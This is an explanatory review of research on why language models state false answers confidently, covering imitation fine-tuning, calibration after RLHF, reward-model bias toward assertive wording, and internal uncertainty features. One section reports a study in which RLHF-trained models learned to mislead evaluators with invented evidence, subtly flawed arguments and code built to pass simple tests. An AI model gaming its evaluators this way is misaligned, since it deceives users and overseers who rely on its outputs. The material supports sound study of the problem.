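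Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a follow-up by Wei and colleagues found a U-shaped curve, with truthfulness falling as models grew, then rising again beyond a certain size. The 2021 TruthfulQA results are therefore better evidence that models can copy misconceptions than that a larger model will do so more often. TruthfulQA also did not measure how confidently models worded their answers, so it cannot show whether they state copied misconceptions more firmly than made-up details.

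### Learning ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Attempts to copy ChatGPT provide the clearest experimental evidence that a model can learn style faster than facts. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned smaller models (trained them further) on ChatGPT's replies and claimed that these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested those claims with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The main training set included about 50,000 ChatGPT dialogues that users had shared online, along with replies from other public sources.

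About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' replies to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which reply. They rated about 70% of the best copy's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first. The next table shows how the style of one base model, LLaMA, changed with more training on ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4 judged the tone, and the last column compares a second set of ChatGPT replies with the original ones.

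| Share of replies | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| A list where ChatGPT used one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| A summary paragraph where ChatGPT used one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |

LLaMA used an authoritative tone in more than half of its outputs before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies. This fits the idea that much of the tone comes from pretraining, although the figure depends on GPT-4's judgment. After a fairly small amount of further training, the model used the tone in almost all of its outputs.

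Factual accuracy did not improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies also failed to improve on tests of general knowledge and programming. In one example, a copy and ChatGPT both compared two machine-learning methods using an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the copy's answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

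The drop from 20 to 15 may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the score counts only exact matches with a reference answer and a model trained on conversations may phrase a correct answer differently. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that such drops come from a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. When they trained the same model on about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27. The training probably helped it use more of the knowledge it already had, since so few examples could hardly have taught it the answers to different questions. This doesn't change the main finding that the copies took on ChatGPT's tone almost completely but gained little or none of its broader knowledge.

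### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Example answers written by people or by stronger models may contain facts that the model being trained never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

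The researchers sorted questions by whether the model knew the answers. For each question, they used ten different prompts and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

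The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

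Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and *N* is the number of known or unknown examples the model has learned. Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy. After it has learned the unknown ones too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

The model also became worse at recalling facts it had known well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone did not cause this loss, because a model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts still scored 98.4% on the same questions. Gekhman and colleagues treated lower accuracy as a sign of hallucination, but they did not measure how certain the wrong answers sounded.

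Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what the wrong answers are like. When a model can't connect a training question with anything it has learned, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They describe the result as an intelligent "blind guess":

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

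where *s*ᵢ is the target answer for example *i*, 𝓛 is the training loss, and *P* is a single distribution of answers for all the unfamiliar questions.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward the same split. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved toward that distribution.

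They then used "I don't know" as the target answer for unfamiliar trivia questions. The model learned to give that answer more often when new questions were less familiar. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these weren't linked to unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity. Models need training examples that pair admissions of ignorance with questions they can't answer, and adding more admissions does not replace that link.

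The example answers that developers write can therefore contribute to the tone of a model's false answers. If a developer answers a question about an obscure botanist with a full biography, a model that has never seen her name can learn little about her, but it can learn to answer questions about unfamiliar people with exact dates, a birthplace and a list of honors. In an illustration by Kang and colleagues, a model trained on answers with details it may not know gives detailed replies with errors, while one trained on answers without those details gives shorter replies with fewer errors.

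*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025) suggests another route to false answers. It found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The model may then repeat a specific answer from its training where it doesn't belong, as well as copy the general form of such answers. The paper also criticizes earlier studies for concentrating on question answering and for mixing different types of knowledge in the same training set.

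### Whether a model can represent a truthful author

Joshi and colleagues offer a more optimistic account of what models learn from style. They start from the premise that sources on the internet differ in both style and accuracy. If truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can learn to treat them as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. The model can then infer from a prompt what kind of author is writing and continue as that author would.

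Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning Alpaca, a model based on LLaMA, on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and testing it on the other 164. The questions cover unrelated topics, so the training answers should not have supplied the test answers. According to an automated judge, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. When the researchers rated the answers themselves, the rise was from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help.

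The model may have simply learned to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another source. Training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so untruthfulness transferred more clearly than truthfulness did.

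To control the training text completely, the researchers also trained small models from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for the author who "wrote" it, and each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. The researchers then had the models continue an author's equations using an operator that had never appeared with that author in training.

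When the training data contained a group of consistently truthful authors, the model gave true answers for a new author who had been truthful with the other operators. In another version, the authors were truthful about different operators, with no common pattern. This model had seen true answers for every operator, but it gave false answers for the most truthful new author. The internal activity of models trained with a truthful group contained information about both the true and the false answer, which suggests that they computed both and then selected one.

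A model can select the truthful answer only if it has learned one. It may have learned both the myth about broken mirrors and the correct answer, but it has no correct birthday for Marlowe to select. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit their account to falsehoods that the training text supports and exclude those that models fabricate. A truthful persona could still help with fabricated answers if the model had learned what a careful expert writes when information is missing. But if its examples of expert writing come mostly from experts who had the information, a model imitating an expert will give a date even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

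The results of Zhou and colleagues partly support the persona account. Phrases that named or implied a source improved accuracy on three of their four sets of questions, even though the attribution was invented. On one set of 200 questions, the model answered 66% correctly after "Online says it's" and 63% after a plain prompt, a difference of only about six answers. The poor results after "I'm certain" also fit the account if the model associates the phrase with people asking for help rather than with experts.

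### False claims in an authoritative format

A model that infers reliability from style could also accept a false claim because it looks like an expert's. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this on 20 models in a medical study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did.

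HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the false claims came from online discussions, real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and 300 invented cases that physicians had checked. The researchers ran more than 3.4 million prompts and recorded whether the model accepted the false claim. Mount Sinai's own announcement of the study, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, instead gives nine models and more than a million prompts, so the exact size of the test is unclear.

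The difference between notes and social media can't be attributed to format alone, because the claims differed too. In a discharge note, the false recommendation appeared among true statements about a patient, which could make it harder to spot in any style. Some health myths on social media are also well known, and a model's training data may include corrections of them. A cleaner comparison would put the same false claim into both formats.

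The study also posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten more times, each time with a different logical fallacy supporting the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority and a slippery-slope argument made them more likely to accept it. Because the claim stayed the same, this is better evidence that a sign of authority can itself affect what a model accepts. However, the appeal to authority explicitly cited experts, and an impersonal style that doesn't may have a different effect.

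Giving more weight to a doctor's note than to a stranger's post is usually sensible, but it is risky because anyone can copy the style of a note, and a real note can contain a mistake. With some exceptions, larger models accepted fewer of the false claims, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

### Experiments that vary the register of training text

None of these studies varied the amount of authoritative text in a model's pretraining data. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Register Always Matters*, which they describe as the first study to select pretraining data by register. They trained separate models of 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each. For example, they trained one model only on wikis and information sites, and others only on discussion forums, opinion pieces, instructions or song lyrics.

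The register of the training text had a large effect on test scores. Among models trained on a single register, those trained on instructions or on descriptions of things and people did best, those trained on opinion pieces did surprisingly well, and those trained on news did poorly. A model trained on the natural mixture of registers beat them all. But the tests were standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and did not measure hedging, calibration or how often a model makes up an answer.

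Even with such measurements, the comparison would be hard to interpret because registers differ in content as well as style. The model trained on instructions did very well on questions about physical objects but barely better than chance on world knowledge. If a model trained on wikis made more confident false claims than one trained on forums, the cause could be the tone of its training text or the facts in it.

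*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) varied register on a smaller scale, by training nine existing models further on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal Québec French. Formal text led to better understanding of Québec expressions, by an average of 5.3 points, while grammar scores changed little. The reported results cover language skills but not confidence.

The claim that authoritative training text causes confident false answers is therefore an inference from how pretraining works and from the fine-tuning experiments. Galactica (covered later), which Meta trained on scientific writing, had no matched version trained on the same facts in another style. A direct test would write the same facts as encyclopaedia entries and as hedged conversation, train a model on each version, and ask both models about people who appear in neither training text.

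## How post-training changes confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training affects confidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The plots compare the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training.

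A calibration plot groups a model's answers by confidence, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, which puts the point just below the diagonal. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time, so its point was far below.

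A calibration plot shows the confidence levels at which errors occur, which a single number for calibration error can't show. But unless the plot also marks how many answers are in each confidence group, a group of three answers can look as important as a group of 300. OpenAI's two plots also don't show which part of post-training caused the change.

### Probabilities that become too extreme

A year before OpenAI's report, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same pattern in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. In a brief extra experiment, versions of these models trained with RLHF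 looked very poorly calibrated.

A simple adjustment largely repaired it. If a model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, a temperature *T* changes it to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each. At a temperature of 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, the first option drops to about 68% and each of the others rises to about 11%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model still picks the same answer. One temperature worked for all three sets of questions they tried. RLHF had therefore made these models' probabilities too extreme without removing the information in them. However, they warn that heavier training might do damage that no temperature can repair.

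Pretraining and reinforcement learning favor different behavior. Suppose that 60% of the texts in the training data continue a question with answer A and 40% with answer B. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Suppose also that a reward model scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If the chat model answers A with probability *q* and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when it always answers A. Reinforcement learning thus favors the best-scoring answer, even if its score is only slightly higher.

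If this explanation is right, post-training without such a reward should harm calibration less. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three stages of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained only on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training on example conversations uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the result fits the explanation, but it comes from a single family of models.

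### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also had base models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". When the 52-billion-parameter model was given a few worked examples, answers with a probability above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing it five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved the results on short questions. Without worked examples, the probabilities mostly stayed close to 50% and were poorly calibrated.

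Chat models can also state their confidence as a probability in their answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these stated probabilities with the models' internal confidence on three sets of questions. Many chat models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated internal confidence by asking each question ten times and taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer. In one version of the test, a model stated a probability for a single guess. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the one it rated most probable. Each cell of the next table shows the calibration error of internal confidence, then of the single guess, then of the most probable of four guesses.

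| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science exam (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
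| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

Asking for a number usually helped, but when the models gave a single guess on the science questions, GPT-4 improved only slightly and both Claude models got worse. Asking for four guesses helped much more. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. Having to divide the probability among several guesses may also help.

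Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. On trivia, Llama 2's calibration error halved when it stated its confidence as a number, but a measure of how well its confidence picked out the right answers fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Even with four guesses, GPT-4 had a calibration error of about 0.2 on questions about misconceptions. The error fell to 0.08 when the model chose from phrases such as "likely" and the researchers scored each phrase by how often answers given with it were right on a separate set of questions. Tian and colleagues therefore show that asking these 2023 models for their confidence could recover some of the information that RLHF had obscured in the probabilities, though the numbers they gave could be far from their accuracy.

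### The same models before and after

Newer open models allow a more systematic comparison, because their developers publish both the base and the post-trained version. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They wanted to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the format that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested the two together.

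The table gives the calibration error of the token probabilities for each model in three cases: the base model on a plain prompt, the post-trained model on the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Accuracy, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% to 69% |
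| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% to 74% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68% to 73% |

In every model, accuracy rose but calibration got worse. Post-training accounted for about five sixths of the average increase in calibration error, and the chat template for the rest. The increase was about seven times as large for Gemma 3 4B as for Llama 3.1 70B.

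The researchers then asked the models to state their confidence, as Tian and colleagues had done, and the post-trained models were again worse calibrated than the base models. But this time the stated percentages were not better calibrated than the token probabilities. With the chat template, their average calibration error was about 0.61, nearly three times as high as for the probabilities. This is probably because the two studies asked different questions. Tian and colleagues asked about the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones, so a model that rates every option highly does very badly.

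### Trusting text that looks like its own

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that their models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. They also pointed out that a base model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's. A chat template provides one by labeling the assistant's messages.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed a post-trained model a question and one of its options as the answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They asked for confidence in three ways: as the probability of "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven levels from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, the average differences for the six models were as follows.

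| Way of asking | Extra confidence when the answer looked like the model's own | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven levels | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. They suggest that the model treats an answer's presence in its own message as evidence that it had good reason to choose that answer. But the researchers had inserted the answers themselves, so their presence was not evidence of this.

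The correction needs no retraining. After a chat model has answered, the user copies the answer into a new message, presents it as a proposed answer to the question, and asks how likely it is to be correct. The paper's "up to 26%" gain is the 0.261 in the bottom row, a reduction of 26 points in calibration error. That figure is an average across models for one way of asking, and individual models ranged from 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.436 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on math problems, on TruthfulQA and on questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the gain was 0.08 to 0.11.

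The correction may work less well in use than the experiment suggests, because three quarters of the options were wrong and the models rated all of them too highly. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when answers were presented as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Under these conditions, anything that lowers confidence in every option improves calibration. The researchers did not report discrimination, and in general they saw no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The exception was a group of wrong answers that got up to 60% confidence as the model's own but close to 0% as the user's, and the correction rightly lowered confidence in these.

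The researchers also worded the request for a percentage slightly differently, writing "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Some of the effect may come from this wording rather than the position of the text, although a user who wants a second opinion can change both.

### How preference training can reward assurance

Training with a reward raises a model's internal confidence by sharpening its probabilities, but a reader sees only the wording. Preference training can change the wording too, even if nobody intends it to.

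Suppose two replies give the same date for the opening of a bridge. One states it flatly, and the other adds "I think, but I'm not certain". An annotator who can't check the date has to choose on other grounds. Suppose that annotators pick the flat reply in 55% of such pairs. The reward model then learns from their choices by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr)\bigr]$$

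Here *R* is the score, *x* is the question, *y*_c is the chosen reply, *y*_r is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for these pairs is lowest when σ of the difference equals the share of annotators' choices that went to the flat reply, 0.55. The flat reply then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, more than the hedged one. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the score only as far as annotators notice it.

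In the last step, the chat model learns to produce replies that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty of strength β from the score for moving away from the starting model. If training fully optimizes this penalized score, it multiplies the odds of a flat reply over a hedged one by *e* to the power of 0.20/β. If β is 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that hedged half of the time before training would hedge only 12% of the time afterward. A slight preference among annotators can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

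Real training seldom reaches this ideal, and the same mechanism also works in favor of the truth. If annotators can tell that a date is wrong, they will prefer a reply that admits doubt or gives the right one. The outcome depends on which differences people notice and how they weigh them. (Exam-style scoring, which gives no credit for "I don't know", adds a separate incentive to answer.)

### What raters miss and what they mark down

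Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences people's ratings of model output. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. Training on such ratings would therefore penalize a model more for declining to answer than for being wrong.

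In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers who had not seen these instructions checked the texts for errors. The researchers checked 300 of the texts for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They judged the cautious texts to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

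Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, because people may also perceive good answers as more confident. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models rated equal in quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

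Assertive writing includes much more than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain it's", but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked at these phrases separately. It compared three related GPT-3 models, using prompts that encouraged expressions of confidence. The base model and the version trained on examples used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the reverse was true of the version trained with RLHF.

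The team then used an open reward model to score replies, in 30 common phrasings, to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the formula above applies to these scores, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that people prefer the plain one.

Actual annotators were much less one-sided. In the data sets behind the reward model, 5.02% of the rejected texts contained hedges, compared with 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators don't favor emphasis but do mark down hedges. However, the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, for example because people hedge when they don't know the answer. The capital city test avoids much of that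 problem by varying only the phrasing. Plain statements did best in that test, and chat models usually give false dates and names in the same form.

Stated confidence scores also affect how reward models rate answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score higher, even for answers that people had rejected, where high confidence makes the answer worse. Few training sets for reward models contain explicit confidence scores, so the models had little chance to learn how to interpret them.

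### When approval rises and accuracy does not

These studies show that preferences can favor confidence, but they don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on those preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

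The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other was based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The researchers had too little human data for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Human evaluators in a pilot study had also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

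New evaluators then judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program. Approval rose after training in all three setups, but correctness hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong judgments | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
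| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its outputs wrongly more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. They also became more confident that wrong outputs were right.

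After training, the model made wrong answers more convincing not only through tone but also by backing them with selected or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. The programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong. Wen and colleagues used a standard training method and did not intend or instruct the models to deceive, but the models learned to produce whatever earned approval.

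The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read carefully in the three minutes allowed. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors, which limits how far the result generalizes. But the setting is fairly realistic, since people who ask a chat model about a long document are often trying to avoid reading it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies a related change, using "bullshit" to mean output that is indifferent to the truth. It examines Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B models after RLHF and concludes that such output emerges systematically when training pursues the preferences people express. Indifference to the truth is broader than overconfidence, because a vague reply that commits to nothing can also show it. The paper therefore supports the view that people can approve of answers that aren't true, but it is less direct evidence about confident wording.

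### Training on a warmer tone

A developer who trains a model only to change its tone may also change its accuracy. Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) reports a test of this, published in *Nature*, by researchers at Oxford University's Internet Institute. The researchers fine-tuned four open models and GPT-4o to sound warmer, meaning that readers would see them as friendly, sociable and well-intentioned.

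The warmer models made more errors. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user mentioned feeling sad. Because any fine-tuning can damage a model, the researchers also trained models toward a cold tone for comparison. The cold models did not show the same rise in errors, which suggests that warmth was the cause.

The errors in the experiment probably have a cause specific to warmth. People sometimes soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model that learns to write warmly may learn to do the same. The impersonal style of an encyclopaedia carries no comparable pressure to agree, so training for an authoritative tone could have a different effect. The experiment does show that developers can't assume they can change a model's tone without affecting its accuracy.

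### Where calibration holds up or improves

Post-training reduces some misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and it also improves many other answers. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, wrong answers fell from 32% to 27% on average. A user of the post-trained models would therefore see fewer errors, but the models' probabilities would be less useful for spotting them.

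Calibration does not always get worse after post-training. Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. In nine of these 12 comparisons, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence was lower after RLHF than before. Yet they write that calibration can get worse after ordinary RLHF, and *Position* (2026) cites them among its evidence that this can happen after reinforcement learning.

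Calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge, as the largest improvement shows. On math word problems with written reasoning, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the error, or about 98% before and nearly 100% after. In that case, the error fell because accuracy rose toward a confidence level that was already near the maximum.

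Leng and colleagues also ran RLHF with extra prompts that asked the model for a confidence score, while an unmodified reward model rated the replies. This raised the calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons with ordinary RLHF. It tests their explanation more directly than ordinary RLHF does, because the reward model's preference for high confidence scores can affect stated confidence only if the replies contain scores. They then corrected the reward, which belongs with the experiments on admitting doubt.

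Models that handle both images and text are another exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models on questions about pictures before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. Calibration worsened on some question sets but improved on more, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning may not directly determine the change. These models had learned a new task during fine-tuning, so they had more accuracy to gain than a text model that already knew most of the answers.

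## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

The sentence "Edith Marlowe was born in Shrewsbury" reads the same whether a model has learned the fact or made it up. Asking again can expose the difference, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, and base models can partly predict which of their own answers are right. Both findings suggest that a model has some internal signal of uncertainty even when its wording shows none. Several groups have looked for this signal by recording the numbers inside a network as it processes a question, then changing those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

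### Probes, features and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates by adding to its values. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP sublayers transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logits determine each token's probability.

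A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for factual errors, they might record the activations for a thousand questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the marks. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about errors.

A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognizable, such as text about basketball. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few at a time:

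$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, *d*ⱼ is a pattern in the dictionary, and *a*ⱼ is how active that pattern is. The autoencoder learns the patterns without labels, so researchers work out what a feature represents afterward, mostly by reading the texts that activate it.

Probes and features by themselves show only correlations. A probe might predict errors by detecting how rare a name is, but the model might use that information only to spell the name. To test whether a pattern affects the model's behavior, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations, or remove it, and let the model continue. If the model then declines a question it would otherwise have answered, the pattern can influence whether it answers.

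### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the two groups.

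Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for one group, regardless of the type of name. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then intervened on the chat model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every time, and preventing the model from producing that feature made it decline much less often. Boosting the "known" feature had a smaller effect but could cause a hallucination. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown but made up an answer when this feature was boosted. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The boosts were also large, about twice the overall size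 of the activations.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the features must already exist after pretraining. Post-training seems to have connected them to a new behavior, declining to answer, rather than created them. The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads retrieve facts from the position of the name, and boosting the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to that position, even for familiar names.

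The model's answers did not always reflect these signals. When the researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter model whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned toward "yes" even for names it did not know.

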